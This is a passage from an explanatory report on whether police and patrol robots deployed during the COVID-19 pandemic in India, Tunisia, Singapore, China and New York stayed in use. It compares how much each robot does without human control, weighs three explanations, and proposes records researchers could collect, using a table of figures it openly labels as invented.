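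India has the clearest example of a pandemic robot leading to a permanent one. ASC Arjun, which started work in January 2026, is the successor to Captain Arjun, the fever-checking robot at Pune station.

It is much harder to tell whether Tunisia's PGuard robots stayed. The accounts of their patrols in Tunis date from the spring of 2020, so they can't show whether the interior ministry kept the robots on the streets. Evidence of continued sales abroad wouldn't show this either, because Enova was already selling PGuard to foreign companies before the pandemic.

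### Who controls the robots now

Automation has advanced unevenly since 2020. The Hangzhou robots take several steps without a person, while New York's rules forbid Spot to take any.

| Robot | What it does by itself | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Changi patrol robots | Patrol the terminal | Watch the video, talk to the public, respond to incidents |
| GIBSON, Changi | Patrols, or drives to an officer who calls it | Ride it and deal with the incident |
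| Hangzhou traffic robots | Detect offences, warn riders, report them after three reminders | Receive the reports |
| ASC Arjun, India | Matches faces with a database and alerts the control room | Check the match and send officers |
| Spot, New York police | Balances and avoids obstacles | Drive it from the scene throughout |

Few pandemic robots attempted two of the tasks in the table, matching faces and following up on a warning. The Hangzhou robots also use a large language model, a program that generates text, to answer questions about routes, whereas the officer in Tunis had to do all the talking for PGuard. But giving directions is much easier than deciding whether someone has a good excuse for being out.

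Singapore's police let one operator oversee several robots where the technology is mature, and keep officers in charge of critical decisions where it is newer. This could save staff in a way the park trials could not. But the police haven't disclosed how many robots each operator oversees or which systems they consider mature.

The robots in the table still lack the powers of an officer, as Reuters' *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026) reports of the Chinese ones.

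### Three explanations

If the pandemic normalised patrol robots, agencies that used them in 2020 should have kept using them, and the public should have objected less. Captain Arjun and its successor fit this pattern best, and their change from fever checks to facial recognition is function creep. But Captain Arjun already had software to look for "suspicious activity", so the railway police may have wanted a security robot all along and seen the pandemic as a good time to build one. French police drones similarly began with improvised lockdown flights and later gained a permanent legal basis, although the law doesn't let police use them to enforce health rules.

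In New York, at least, patrol robots do not appear to have become normal. The public outcry over Spot came in 2021, during the pandemic, and the robot returned under rules that ban patrols.

Singapore fits the second explanation, that the pandemic only sped up an existing trend, but the evidence for the trend is clearer than the evidence that the pandemic sped it up. The police were testing robots in 2018, used them in dormitories in 2020, moved them into an airport terminal in 2023 and planned the next expansion for 2027. They might well have had robots in the airport by 2023 without a pandemic. The dormitory patrols may have given them useful experience, but they have published nothing showing that it brought the airport robots forward.

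The third explanation, that most pandemic uses ended, is the best supported for the specific jobs that robots took on in 2020. O-R3, Spot and Xavier all stopped reminding Singaporeans about distancing. This doesn't prove that the trials failed, since agencies had planned some of them to be short. Robot programmes also end in ordinary times. At least 62 per cent of the American programmes in Proof News's count ended, and that count covers eleven years and mostly ordinary security work. If pandemic patrols ended at a similar rate, the emergency would have made little difference to their chances of lasting.

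These explanations can each be true in different places. They also apply to different things, since an agency can end a distancing patrol and still keep buying robots.

### Records that would separate them

Counting the robots in use today would not be enough. Suppose a police force had four robots in 2019 and was adding one a year, then bought five extra in 2020. The invented figures below show how many robots the force would have in later years under each explanation.

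| | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pandemic | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| The extra robots left service by 2022 | 4 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| The force had only bought early | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Robots became normal, and the extra ones stayed | 4 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |

The first three rows are identical by 2026, so only yearly figures could show whether the force had retired its pandemic robots or just bought robots earlier than it otherwise would have. Researchers would also need figures from before 2020, and from similar forces that used no robots during the pandemic, to estimate what would have happened without it.

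Agencies hold most of this information in purchase contracts, leases and maintenance logs. Records of dropped trials matter most because news outlets are more likely to cover a robot's launch than its removal, which makes permanent use look more common than it is. A useful record would include the planned end date, the actual one, the reason for stopping, the staff hours spent escorting and repairing the robot, and what the agency used instead.

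Researchers could start with the 45 patrol and surveillance deployments from 2020 in Aymerich-Franch and Ferrer's survey and ask each operator what happened next, as Proof News did with American security robots. Some operators would not reply. New York's police gave almost no information about the K5 to a watchdog legally required to audit them, and a private company that lent a robot to a hospital for a few weeks has even less reason to answer.
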